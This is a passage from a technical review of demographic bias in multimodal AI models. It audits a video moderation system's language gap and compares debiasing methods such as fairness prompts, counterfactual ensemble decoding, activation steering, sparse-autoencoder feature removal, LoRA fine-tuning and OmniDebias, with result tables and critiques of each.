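Subasi and Chudziak also removed one input at a time, without retraining. Removing the transcript or the on-screen text left the gap unchanged. Replacing the video with a blank frame reduced the gap to zero, which might suggest that the video caused it.

| Version | Vietnamese, wrongly flagged | English, wrongly flagged | Not identified, wrongly flagged | Largest gap | Accuracy |
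|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 9.9% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 7.97 points | 94.9% |
| No video | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 74.7% |

Without video, the system flagged every clip, so the false-positive rate was 100 percent for every group and the gap between groups was zero. A system that flagged nothing would also have had no gap. The accuracy of 74.7 percent is the share of test clips that were harmful. The experiment shows that this classifier cannot work without video, but it doesn't show whether video contributed to the original gap.

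The two text results are also weaker than they look. The smallest group has only 12 safe clips, so its rate of wrongly flagged clips can only change in steps of 8.3 points. An unchanged gap therefore means little more than that the system still wrongly flagged two of those 12 clips. The researchers also removed the transcript and the on-screen text separately, so either one might have made up for the loss of the other.

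Removing inputs one at a time has this problem whenever inputs work together. Suppose a system's harm score for a clip is 0.9 with both video and text, 0.3 with only the original video, 0.2 with only the original text and 0.1 with neither. Removing the text lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the video lowers it by 0.7. Together that makes 1.3, although the whole score is only 0.9. Testing all four combinations avoids counting the joint effect twice:

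- video effect = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- text effect = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1
- joint effect = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5

These add up to 0.8, the full difference between having both inputs and having neither. Most of that difference depends on the combination, so neither input alone is the cause.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this calculation, with a different kind of score, to classifiers that combine images and text. They generate a realistic replacement for an input that changes the model's decision, rather than blanking the input. They checked the method on classifiers they had deliberately trained to depend on one input, and it identified that input every time. The method needs only the model's scores, not its activations, so outsiders can use it on commercial models that report a score for each answer.

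The choice of replacement affects the result. A blank frame is unlike anything the moderation system saw in training, so the test partly measures how the system reacts to blank frames. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) compared two reference points for missing medical data, the average patient and a sample of real patients. With one of its methods for filling in missing data, the two reference points produced different estimates of the modalities' contributions. A better test for the moderation system would swap frames between Vietnamese and English clips that have the same correct label, then check whether the gap follows the frames or the text.

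### Whether the text limit matters

The clearest difference between languages arises before either encoder runs. Text is cut off at 64 word pieces, which leaves the median Vietnamese clip with 57.4 percent of its text and the median English clip with 76.2 percent. The difference is statistically significant, though only narrowly after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.042). Subasi and Chudziak attribute it to how the software splits words, because Vietnamese needs 6.9 percent more word pieces per character and they found no significant difference in the amount of text.

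The splitting probably explains only a small part of the difference. If 64 pieces are 57.4 percent of the median Vietnamese text, that text has about 111 pieces, a third more than the median English text, which has about 84. Splitting English text into 6.9 percent more pieces would lower the share it keeps from 76 to about 71 percent, still well above the Vietnamese share of 57 percent. The rest of the difference most likely comes from Vietnamese clips having more text, although the test for that was not significant (p = 0.18). The smaller speech recogniser could also have affected the length of the transcripts. Replacing only the word splitter might therefore help less than a developer expects, while raising the limit would address both the splitting and the longer text.

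The audit does not show that the limit changes any decision, and Subasi and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not retrain the system with a higher one. Any effect may also be small. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the system on video alone, it labeled 88.99 percent of the clips correctly, choosing from four labels, compared with 89.37 percent with all inputs, a difference of three clips out of 790. The two versions may disagree on more clips than that, with errors in both directions, but a system that gains so little from its text may lose little when part of that text is missing.

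The significant result at the input does not confirm the uncertain one at the decision, because the input result compares Vietnamese with English and the 7.97-point gap compares unidentified clips with English. The larger sample makes the input result more certain, but only for that comparison. A language can also be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to a limit. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that text models tend to be less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word, but those languages also tend to have less training data.

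Two experiments could show whether the missing text affects the system's decisions. The more thorough one is to retrain the system with a limit of, say, 256 pieces and compare its decisions for each language. In the other, which needs no retraining, the tester shortens the English texts until the median clip keeps 57 percent of its text, which means a limit of about 48 pieces, and counts how many decisions change. If almost none do, the Vietnamese clips' missing text is unlikely to matter much either, unless the important words tend to come later in Vietnamese clips.

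### A checklist for locating a gap

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. Steps 5 and 6 require access to a model's activations, so only OpenAI can carry them out on GPT-6 and only Google can on Gemini 4. None of these studies covered either model.

1. Confirm the gap at the output. Write down which two groups it compares and how many people or clips it rests on, and recalculate it with one error more or fewer. If that makes the gap disappear, collect more cases before looking for a cause.
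2. Compare what reaches the model. For each group, measure how much the software removes or garbles, including cropped images, skipped frames, transcription errors and text beyond a limit.
3. Repair one of these losses and run the same cases again, as in the comparison of oximeter readings with blood values. A difference at the input that changes no decisions may still deserve fixing, but it did not cause the gap.
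4. Exchange inputs between groups instead of blanking them, and test the combinations as well as each input alone. Every time, check the accuracy and the share of each answer.
5. Use probes to decide where to look next. Compare each one with the same probe trained on shuffled labels, and don't treat readable information as information the model uses. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) changed the part of a picture that a question was about and found that 40 to 97 percent of answers stayed the same, depending on the test, even when a probe on the image encoder detected the change.
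6. Change the activations at the suspected place, and make a random change of the same size for comparison. The suspected place matters if only the first change moves the gap and the model still does its job. If nothing moves, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, so try several layers together before ruling the place out.
7. Trace a learned association back to the training data by counting how often the group and the concept appear together. Then retrain on altered data, at least on a small scale, since the counts alone cannot show the cause.
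8. Plant a fault with a known location, such as a small mark that appears only on one group's images during training, and check that the procedure finds it. If it misses the planted fault, its failure to find a real one means little.

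## Choosing a way to reduce the bias

Debiasing means changing a model's data, training, prompts or activations to reduce bias. A developer's options depend on their access to the model. A company that uses GPT-6 through OpenAI's service can change only what it sends to the model, while one that downloads Gemma 4 can also edit the model's activations or retrain its weights. Deeper changes can reduce bias more, but they can also damage the model, and a damaged model may look fair because it answers badly for everyone. The published tests of these methods used older or smaller models than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

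### Adding a fairness instruction

The easiest method is to tell the model not to judge people by their race, gender or appearance. When Hirota and colleagues added such a sentence to their story prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score fell only from 27.32 to 25.22. Part of that score is due to chance, so a drop of two points could be noise or understate a real improvement.

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tests similar instructions on five open models. It counts the jobs for which a model's probability of answering "yes" differs significantly between women and men. The instructions lowered the average share of such jobs from 56 to 41 percent, but they also lowered the average score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, by 11 percent. A developer could limit this loss by adding the instruction only to requests about people.

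Prompting a model to guard against its own bias can increase the bias or weaken the model's general performance. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such prompts on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated images that show the same worker as a woman and as a man. The model chooses between two related jobs, and the bias score measures how much its choice depends on gender. Asking the model to remove bias from its first answer increased the score for two of the three models. Asking it to explain possible stereotypes before answering reduced the score for all three, but LLaVA-1.5's score on MMBench, a general benchmark, fell from 62.9 to 48.8.

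A model can get worse even as the gap between genders shrinks. For a picture of a legal secretary, one model gave the correct job a probability of 94 percent in one version and 77 percent in the version with the other gender. With the explanation prompt, the probabilities fell to 16 and 6 percent. The gap shrank from 16 to 10 points because the model now almost always rated the wrong job as more likely.

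### Choosing the examples in the prompt

Developers often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, varied the gender of the people in these examples for six open models. They measured

gap = error rate for men − error rate for women

In one task, the model saw a person at work and continued a sentence with "his" or "her". Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had a gap of −27.5 points, meaning it made more mistakes about women. Giving it eight examples that all showed women reversed the bias instead of removing it, and the gap became +27.2 points.

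The effect on captions was smaller. The table shows results for Phi-3.5-Vision with eight examples. BLEU measures how closely captions match human-written ones, and CLIPScore measures how well they fit the picture.

| Examples | Gender gap | BLEU | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| Random | −1.01 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Men only | −1.88 | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Women only | +2.14 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
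| Equal numbers | −0.75 | 36.5 | 32.0 |
| Pictures most similar to the new one | −2.25 | 36.7 | 32.1 |

The quality scores are nearly the same for all five sets of examples, so a developer looking only at them would miss the change in bias. Choosing the most similar pictures did not help, partly because two thirds of the available examples showed men. Using equal numbers of men and women is the safest choice, but the difference from random examples is too small to prove a benefit. Xiang and colleagues began every balanced set with a man and ended it with a woman, so the order may have affected the result.

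They then replaced the photographs in the examples with generated pictures and kept the captions. Among captions that mentioned gender, the gap narrowed in 24 of 32 comparisons and widened in six, but only two of the changes exceeded half a point. The models also mentioned gender less often. For questions about a picture's content, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference.

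### Combining predictions for several versions of a person

Some methods change the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. Self-Debias, an older method, runs the prompt a second time with text that encourages a biased answer, then suppresses words that this text makes more likely. It needs only the model's output probabilities. But in tests by Xiao and colleagues, it left LLaVA-1.5's gender bias almost unchanged (23.2 before, 23.3 after) and more than doubled the time per answer.

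Their own method, counterfactual ensemble decoding, also changes these probabilities, but it needs full access to the model. A service that reports output probabilities is not enough. The method works as follows for two groups:

1. Collect 1,000 photographs of each group and train a simple classifier on the image activations at every layer. The classifier's weights give a direction, d, that separates the groups.
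2. For a new photograph, move the activations, h, away from the person's apparent group. P is the classifier's estimate of that group, σ the usual spread of activations at that layer and α the chosen strength:

   shifted h = h − α × P × σ × d

3. Run the language model on both the original and the shifted activations. Compare their word probabilities at several middle and late layers, and pick the layer where they differ most.
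4. Give each word a weight for each version. If p is a word's probability in the original version and q its probability in the shifted one, then

   u = −p × log p and v = −q × log q

   w = exp(−γu) / (exp(−γu) + exp(−γv))

   The shifted version's weight is 1 − w, and γ controls how strongly the weights respond to u and v.
5. Combine the two versions' scores for each word, z and z′, and convert the results into probabilities:

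   new probabilities = softmax(w × z + (1 − w) × z′)

6. Discard words that were very unlikely in the original version, so that the mixture cannot produce nonsense.

Suppose a picture of a man gives "doctor" 80 percent and "nurse" 20 percent, while the shifted version gives 30 and 70 percent. With γ = 1 and log probabilities as the scores, the mixture gives "doctor" about 57 percent. If a matching picture of a woman gives 30 and 70 percent, and its shifted version 80 and 20 percent, "doctor" again gets about 57 percent and the gap between the two pictures disappears.

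Equal weights would also give 57 percent in this example, which suggests that step 4 adds little. The experiments support this, as changing γ from 0.25 to 4 moved LLaVA's bias score only from 7.86 to 7.99. The choice of layer mattered more, since always using the last layer gave a score of 11.1.

| Model | Gender bias, before → after | Accuracy on jobs | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 | 62.9 → 62.5 |
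| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 77.7 → 76.0 | 83.9 → 81.7 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 82.6 → 82.4 |

The method also reduced racial bias by 48 percent on average in a test where models matched faces to jobs, descriptions and personality traits. Without the method, LLaVA matched the word "terrorist" to a Black person 39 percent of the time and to a White person 12 percent of the time. With it, the figures were 29 and 25 percent. The method also increased the time LLaVA took to write 128 tokens from 5.5 to 7.8 seconds. Correcting for race should take longer than correcting for gender, because four racial groups require three shifted versions of each picture.

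These are good results, but Xiao and colleagues tuned the strength α for each model and test on a tenth of that test's data, while the competing methods kept their original settings. A developer with a new task would need labelled examples to tune α the same way. Setting α too high also brings the bias back. Raising it from 1 to 3 lowered LLaVA's bias score by 2.6 points, but raising it further to 9 increased the score by 2.8 points.

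Another sign of failure is a change in details unrelated to gender. In a published example, LLaVA first described a female CEO as "attractive" and wearing a brown jacket and white shirt. After debiasing, its description omitted "attractive" but gave her a pink and white outfit, so at least one description of her clothes was wrong. Testers should compare the clothing, objects and actions described before and after debiasing, since a count of stereotypical words would miss such errors.

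### Steering away from protected attributes

Other methods edit the model's activations while it answers. *GGSS* (2026), which tests one such method on four models, points out that these methods leave the original model unchanged and let developers adjust the correction when their definition of bias changes.

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, wanted models to stop mentioning people's race, age, gender or body type unnecessarily. Their main method, PAR, gives the model 256 generated pictures with a question such as what race the person is, and 256 ordinary requests. The average difference in activations gives a direction, a, which they scale to length 1. They then remove that direction at every layer of the language model:

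new h = h − (a · h) × a

If a = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the new activation is (0, 4). ShiftDC, a safety correction, also edits one direction, but it restores the value a caption would have produced, whereas PAR always sets the value to zero.

A second version, PARzero, needs no example pictures. It slightly changes the image tokens so that words about the attribute become more likely, and uses the resulting change in activations as the direction. It has to repeat this calculation for every image.

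The table shows how many mentions of an attribute GPT-4o found per 1,000 answers. Llama is Llama 3.2 Vision.

| Model, images and attribute | Unchanged | PAR | PARzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, generated images, race | 235 | 46 | 257 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FACET photographs, age | 242 | 102 | 257 |
| Llama, FACET photographs, race | 136 | 24 | 77 |
| Llama, FACET photographs, gender | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 |
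| Llama, COCO photographs, gender | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 |

PAR greatly reduced mentions of race for both models but made Llama mention gender more often when describing photographs. PARzero did little for LLaVA. These results contradict Ratzlaff and colleagues' claim that both methods reduced mentions on all three image sets and by both of their measures. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For gender in Llama's answers about FACET, a count of word pairs fell from 329 to 120 while GPT-4o's count rose. People would need to read a sample of the answers to determine which is right.

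PAR also removed useful information. In LLaVA's answers about generated images, correct mentions of the person's job fell by 13 to 30 percent, depending on the attribute removed. The model did as well as before when asked directly about the job, so it could still recognise the job but mentioned it less often unprompted. This may be because the two sets of requests PAR uses to find its direction differ in their pictures and type of question, as well as in whether they concern race. The direction may therefore also contain a general tendency to describe people.

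A model can avoid the word "Black" and still give Black characters worse jobs, so fewer mentions do not guarantee equal treatment. As a partial check on treatment, Ratzlaff and colleagues counted negative answers for each racial group. With PAR, the largest difference between groups fell from 20 to 14 per 1,000 for LLaVA and from 41 to 29 for Llama. With PARzero, it fell to 11 for LLaVA but rose to 49 for Llama.

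### Switching off features tied to demographics

DebiasLens, the method in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026), targets smaller parts of the activations. It adds a small network called a sparse autoencoder to the image or text encoder. This network converts the encoder's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list.

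The researchers trained the autoencoder on faces without using demographic labels. They then used labels to find features that are active for at least 90 percent of one group's pictures but not for other groups'. Setting the strongest of these to zero before the reconstruction gives an altered activation, r. The model receives a mixture of r and the original, v:

new v = α × r + (1 − α) × v

The setting α directly controls the trade-off. For CLIP, the table shows how unevenly searches return pictures of women and men, and how accurately the model recognises ten easy types of object. For LLaVA-1.5, it shows the share of traits, skills and jobs with a significant gender difference, and the model's score on MME, a general test.

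| α | CLIP, gender skew | CLIP, objects recognised | LLaVA, items with a gender difference | LLaVA, MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 62% | 1,440 |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0% | 53% | 1,496 |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 50% | 1,454 |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 48% | 1,360 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 41% | 1,152 |

Up to about α = 0.6, bias falls with little loss of performance. Beyond that, CLIP soon fails to recognise easy objects. When the method was applied to CLIP's text encoder, the skew fell to 7.1 at α = 0.6 but rose again to 13.2 at α = 1. An overall score can also hide a larger loss on one type of task. At α = 0.6, InternVL2-8B lost 2 percent of its score on MME's perception questions but 11 percent on its reasoning questions.

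Switching off gender features probably isn't what reduces the gender skew. When An and colleagues switched off random features in CLIP's image encoder instead, the gender skew at α = 0.6 was 14.1, compared with 13.9 when they switched off the gender features. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from replacing part of the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The choice of features mattered more for age and race. The age skew was 95.8 with random features off and 83.2 with age features off, and the race skew was 61.0 with random features off and 55.8 with race features off.

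DebiasLens also does not hide a person's gender from the model. A classifier could still identify gender from the mixed activations 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.9 percent before. DebiasLens therefore does not give developers a guarantee that the model cannot use gender.

### Changing the training data

If an encoder has learned a stereotype from its training pictures, developers can change those pictures. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied balanced data for CLIP-style models. Balancing means both making groups appear equally often and breaking the link between a group and a concept. For example, if 80 of 100 pictures of engineers show men, counting each picture of a woman four times makes the totals equal. But any oddity in those 20 pictures, such as an unusual background, then also counts four times.

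Researchers found that balancing the training data tends to improve classification but can make a model worse at finding the right text for an image. Better data and a better model design can offset that loss. When the data was also filtered for quality, balancing it raised the SigLIP-B/16 model's score for matching images to captions from 86 to 87 percent and its classification accuracy from 77 to 77.5 percent. Balancing is most practical for developers who already plan to train an encoder.

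Correcting a model that is already trained takes less data. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (2024) introduces a set of counterfactual pictures covering 18 social concepts, and trains models on examples that reverse the stereotype as well as on balanced ones. It reports a 55 percent reduction in bias for LLaVA-7B on the paper's own set and 50 percent for Qwen-VL-7B on FairFace, with no loss on general tests. The FairFace result is more informative because other researchers built that set. Training against a stereotype could also create the opposite one, so testers should report which group each remaining gap favours.

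In medicine, the aim is usually for a model to find disease equally well in everyone. *FairLLaVA* (2026) fine-tunes a small part of a model that writes reports on medical images, so that the model relies on the image rather than on demographic cues. In the paper's examples, the original model reports an important finding for a patient from one group but omits it for a patient from another, while the retrained model more consistently reports it for both. Selected examples can't show how often this happens, so a hospital would need the rate of missed findings for each group, before and after training.

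### Weighing less bias against lost ability

The most useful comparison of methods is in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, because it applies them to the same five models and tests general ability each time. Besides the fairness instructions, it covers:

- **Prompt tuning**, which learns 20 extra tokens and inserts them before each prompt.
- **Pruning**, which removes parts of the model that affect gender bias but seem unimportant for other tasks.
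- **Full fine-tuning**, which retrains all the layers of the language model.
- **LoRA fine-tuning**, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The first three columns of results show the share of traits, skills and jobs with a significant gender difference, so lower is better. The other columns show the change in general test scores. All figures are averages over the five models.

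| Method | Traits | Skills | Jobs | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – | – |
| Fairness instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

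LoRA offers the best compromise for most purposes. It more than halved the share of skills with a gender difference, and it lowered scores on MMBench and SEED-Bench-2 about as much as the fairness instruction did. Full fine-tuning reduced bias further, but it lowered the MMBench score more than twice as much as LoRA. Prompt tuning has the lowest bias scores because it nearly ruins the models.

The averages hide large differences between models. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the measured bias in skills and jobs for InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, which initially had the least bias, both kinds of fine-tuning increased it. A method that helps one model may not help another, so developers should measure their model's bias first.

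The training goal is also questionable. Except for the fairness instruction, which involves no training, all the methods tried to minimise

loss = |P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

These questions can't be answered from a photograph, so "unsure" is the correct answer. But the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability equally between "yes" and "no", leaving none for "unsure". The researchers chose this goal partly because the models rarely answered "unsure" and partly to stop them from ignoring the answer format. A model trained this way may treat women and men equally by guessing about both. A developer who wants the model to admit uncertainty should reward "unsure" on these questions and also train it on questions with clear answers, so that it doesn't learn to say "unsure" every time.

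It is better to set a maximum acceptable loss on the tasks that matter, and then choose the method that reduces bias most within that limit, than to rank methods by a single score that combines bias and ability. Ranking them this way assumes that everyone would give up the same amount of ability for the same reduction in bias. The scores can also be too close to settle the choice. An and colleagues give DebiasLens a trade-off score of 1.54, compared with 1.30 for LoRA, but removing 5 percent of the model scored 1.53.

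### When a model needs to know someone's age or sex

Some differences in a model's results between groups are correct. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using a formula that includes age and sex. For a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives an estimated filtration rate of about 86 mL/min/1.73 m² for a 25-year-old man and 46 for an 80-year-old woman. A rate that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. A model that ignored age and sex would give both patients the same estimate and could miss kidney disease in the woman.

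The equation also shows why developers should decide separately whether to keep each attribute. Its 2021 version dropped race but kept age and sex. A tool that removed all demographic information would discard the useful attributes along with the harmful one.

The same problem arises outside medicine. A blind user who asks for a description of a family photograph may want to know who is a child and who is an adult, so a method that suppresses mentions of age would make the answer worse. But when a user asks for advice about income or honesty, age gives the model only a stereotype to rely on.

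To detect this harm, a tester needs cases in which the attribute should change the answer as well as cases in which it should not. Suppose there are 100 pairs of each kind:

| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer should change, and does | 90 | 50 |
| Answer should stay the same, but changes | 30 | 5 |

The full test shows that the model lost 40 correct adjustments, which would be unacceptable in a clinic. Testing only the second kind would have missed this loss and made the result look like a great success.

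Developers can switch LoRA weights and activation edits on or off, so they can often limit a correction to certain tasks. A hospital could use the correction when the model writes a letter and leave it off when it calculates a dose. The rule for when to apply the correction then needs its own test. Methods such as MultiFair and FAME suit diagnosis better because they are designed to perform equally well across groups without hiding who the patient is.

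### Which method to try first

The losses in this table come from the tests described above. They are a starting point for planning, but another model's losses may differ. Outside developers can use only the methods in the first two rows on GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

| Access | Purpose | Try first | Loss to plan for | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Fewer unsupported judgements about people | A fairness instruction, only on requests about people | Up to 11% on general tests if it is in every prompt | The gap shrinks because correct answers become rarer |
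| Prompt only | Captions based on examples | Equal numbers of examples from each group | No clear loss in caption quality | Errors rise for either group |
| Activations and decoding | Similar answers whoever is in the picture | Counterfactual ensemble decoding | Up to 2.3 points on MMBench and 42% more time | Clothing, objects or actions change in descriptions |
| Activations | Fewer needless mentions of race or age | PAR | Up to 30% fewer mentions of the person's job | Mentions rise on either measure |
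| Activations, plus training a small network | A correction with adjustable strength | DebiasLens, with α no higher than 0.6 | Little for LLaVA, but 11% on reasoning for InternVL2 | Switching off random features works as well |
| Model weights | A larger reduction with moderate loss | LoRA fine-tuning | 5–14% on the three general tests | Bias rises, as it did for LLaVA-1.5-13B |
| Model weights | The largest reduction, for a narrow product | Full fine-tuning | 14–24% on the same tests | The product's own task suffers |
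| Model weights, medical use | Equal detection of disease | Training like that in *FairLLaVA*, with age and sex still available | No increase in missed findings for any group | Correct differences by age or sex disappear |
| Original training data | Removing a stereotype from an encoder | Balanced data with quality filtering | Possibly worse matching of images and text | A few repeated pictures dominate a group |

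## Checking whether a correction carries over to other inputs and groups

Making a model's image descriptions fairer to women may not change how it answers typed or spoken questions, and it may make the model less fair to older people. To find out, a tester has to measure each combination of input type and sensitive attribute on the same cases before and after the correction.

Suppose a model accepts text, pictures and speech, and the tester measures gender, race, age and disability bias for each, which makes 12 combinations. If the developer corrects only gender bias in answers about pictures, the tester can check the other 11 to see whether the benefit spread and whether anything got worse. With 11 separate tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43 percent, so one small worsening is a reason to collect more cases before rejecting the correction.

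*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses this design on three text models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). It measures bias on nine sensitive attributes, trains the models against gender bias alone, and then measures all nine again. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which also covers text models, reports that reducing bias for one attribute can raise or lower it for others. Religion was closely tied to the other attributes, perhaps because the models do not clearly separate religious from racial bias. But the test has far fewer questions about religion and gender than about the other attributes, so some of these side effects may be noise.

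### How OmniDebias looks for a shared bias

Most debiasing methods need a separate target for each attribute. OmniDebias, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, instead looks for what a model's biases have in common. It builds on their finding that changing a person's gender shifts a model's activations in different directions for different jobs. The method has six steps:

1. For each context c, such as a job, subtract the activations, h, for one group from those for another:

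   d(c) = h(male, c) − h(female, c)

2. Subtract the average difference across all contexts:

   r(c) = d(c) − average d

3. Remove the parts of r that describe the jobs themselves, so that the method does not mistake what a surgeon does for a stereotype about surgeons.
4. Find the three directions that account for most of what remains. Do this for each attribute and each kind of input.
5. Combine the directions for gender, race and age within each kind of input, then combine the results across kinds of input. Keep only the few strongest shared directions, Φ.
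6. Change the model's weights, W, so that its layers can no longer add anything along those directions:

   new W = (I − ΦΦᵀ) × W

   I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the weights unchanged.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the difference between men and women was (3, 1) for surgeons and (3, −1) for nurses. The average difference is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for surgeons and (0, −1) for nurses. Only the second number varies between jobs, so the method sets it to zero, turning an activation of (5, 2) into (5, 0). The first number, which separates men from women in both jobs, stays the same, so the activation still encodes the person's gender.

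The example also shows that OmniDebias can remove only biases that vary between contexts. If a model rates women as less competent by the same amount in every job, that bias is part of the average difference, which the method treats as legitimate knowledge about gender and keeps.

A second version of OmniDebias fine-tunes the model instead of editing its weights once. It penalises activations that lie along the shared directions and recomputes those directions in each of five rounds of training. Neither version needs anyone to supply correct answers.

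### Three tests on one model

Lin and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-7B, which can both interpret and generate images, in three ways.

- **Text answers.** The model described, for example, a male and a female CEO. The score measures how much the two sets of answers differ in meaning, so lower is better.
- **Generated images.** The model drew people in various jobs from prompts that did not mention a group. The score is 1 minus the normalised total variation distance, so 1 means equal numbers from each group and higher is better.
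- **Image descriptions.** The model chose one of 18 social concepts for each picture, covering personality, responsibility and education. The score is called skew, and lower is better.

Skew compares each group's share of the pictures to which the model gives a label with its share of the pictures that have that label in the dataset:

skew = average of |log(share among the model's choices / share in the dataset)|

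The average covers all groups and concepts. Suppose women appear in half the pictures that the dataset labels "good student", but in only 39 percent of those the model labels that way. With natural logarithms, the result is 0.25 for women and 0.20 for men, which averages to about 0.22, the same as the unchanged model's gender score. Skew treats the dataset's labels as correct, although a picture can't show someone's personality.

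The table gives the scores for gender, race and age, in that order. ENTIGEN adds a fairness instruction to the prompt, and FairImagen removes demographic information from the model's weights. CSD is the counter-stereotype training from *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, and CDA trains the model on data balanced across groups.

| Version | Text answers (lower is better) | Generated images (higher is better) | Image descriptions (lower is better) |
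|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.16 / 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.40 |
| ENTIGEN | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.20 |
| FairImagen | 0.16 / 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 0.14 |
| CSD | 0.16 / 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.34 |
| CDA | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.44 |
| OmniDebias, edited weights | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.37 / 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.12 / 0.17 / 0.23 |
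| OmniDebias, fine-tuned | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.39 / 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.21 |

CSD is the clearest case of a correction that did not carry over. It cut gender skew in image descriptions from 0.22 to 0.02, but the text scores stayed the same and the generated images became slightly less balanced. CSD trains only on labelled pictures, so it never directly rewards fairer text. The benefit did not spread even though CSD retrained the layers that handle all three tasks.

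One attribute can get worse while others improve. CDA almost eliminated gender and race skew in the descriptions, but age skew rose from 0.40 to 0.44, even though the training data was also balanced for age. Lin and colleagues argue that separate targets for each attribute interfere with each other. They may be right, but they report no confidence intervals, and the test has only 2,000 pictures, or about 110 per concept. Skew is also very sensitive to small groups. If 4 of 110 pictures for a concept show older people and the model's choices include only 2 of them, that group's skew is about 0.69.

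### Gains and limits of OmniDebias

Both versions of OmniDebias improved every score in the table. The weight-editing version also did so on BAGEL, a second model that generates images. Lin and colleagues did not fine-tune BAGEL because its design would have required changes to the methods. No other method was as consistent, but several did better on particular scores. For example, CSD had a gender skew of 0.02 in descriptions, compared with 0.12 or 0.14 for OmniDebias.

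That difference arose partly because CSD and CDA learned from the correct labels for similar pictures, while OmniDebias received no labels. Labels help here because a model that labels every picture correctly has no skew. CSD or CDA would be the better starting point for a developer who cares only about describing images and has labelled examples, provided that the age results are acceptable.

Most of the gains in text are only 0.01 or 0.02, which could be noise, since the model gave only 12 answers for each job and group. The gains in generated images are larger but leave most of the imbalance in place. With two genders, a score of 0.25 is equivalent to a split of about 88 to 12, and 0.39 to about 80 to 20. When the researchers assigned genders in equal numbers in the prompts, the score still reached only 0.46. Either Janus-Pro often failed to follow the instruction, or the software misclassified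 many faces, which would make the scores unreliable.

ENTIGEN, a simple instruction, came close to OmniDebias on Janus-Pro. It matched or beat the weight-editing version on five of the nine scores in the table and needs no access to the weights. But on BAGEL, it worsened all three description scores, with age skew rising from 0.47 to 0.55.

Lin and colleagues also tested socio-economic status, which they had left out of the correction. The difference between answers about wealthy and poor people fell from 0.35 to 0.32 with edited weights and to 0.28 with fine-tuning. This is the right kind of test, but the result for edited weights is weak evidence of a shared bias, because a one-sentence instruction to be fair "in gender, race and age" lowered the score to 0.31 without mentioning wealth. A lower score is not always better here either, because descriptions of a poor doctor and a wealthy one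 should differ in some ways.

Editing the weights also made Janus-Pro's text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict, rose by 15 percent, from 7.74 to 8.91. Fine-tuning raised it only to 7.87, and BAGEL's perplexity did not change. Both versions of the correction made Janus-Pro's images match their prompts slightly less well. Lin and colleagues did not test reasoning or general knowledge, so a developer would have to measure any losses there separately.

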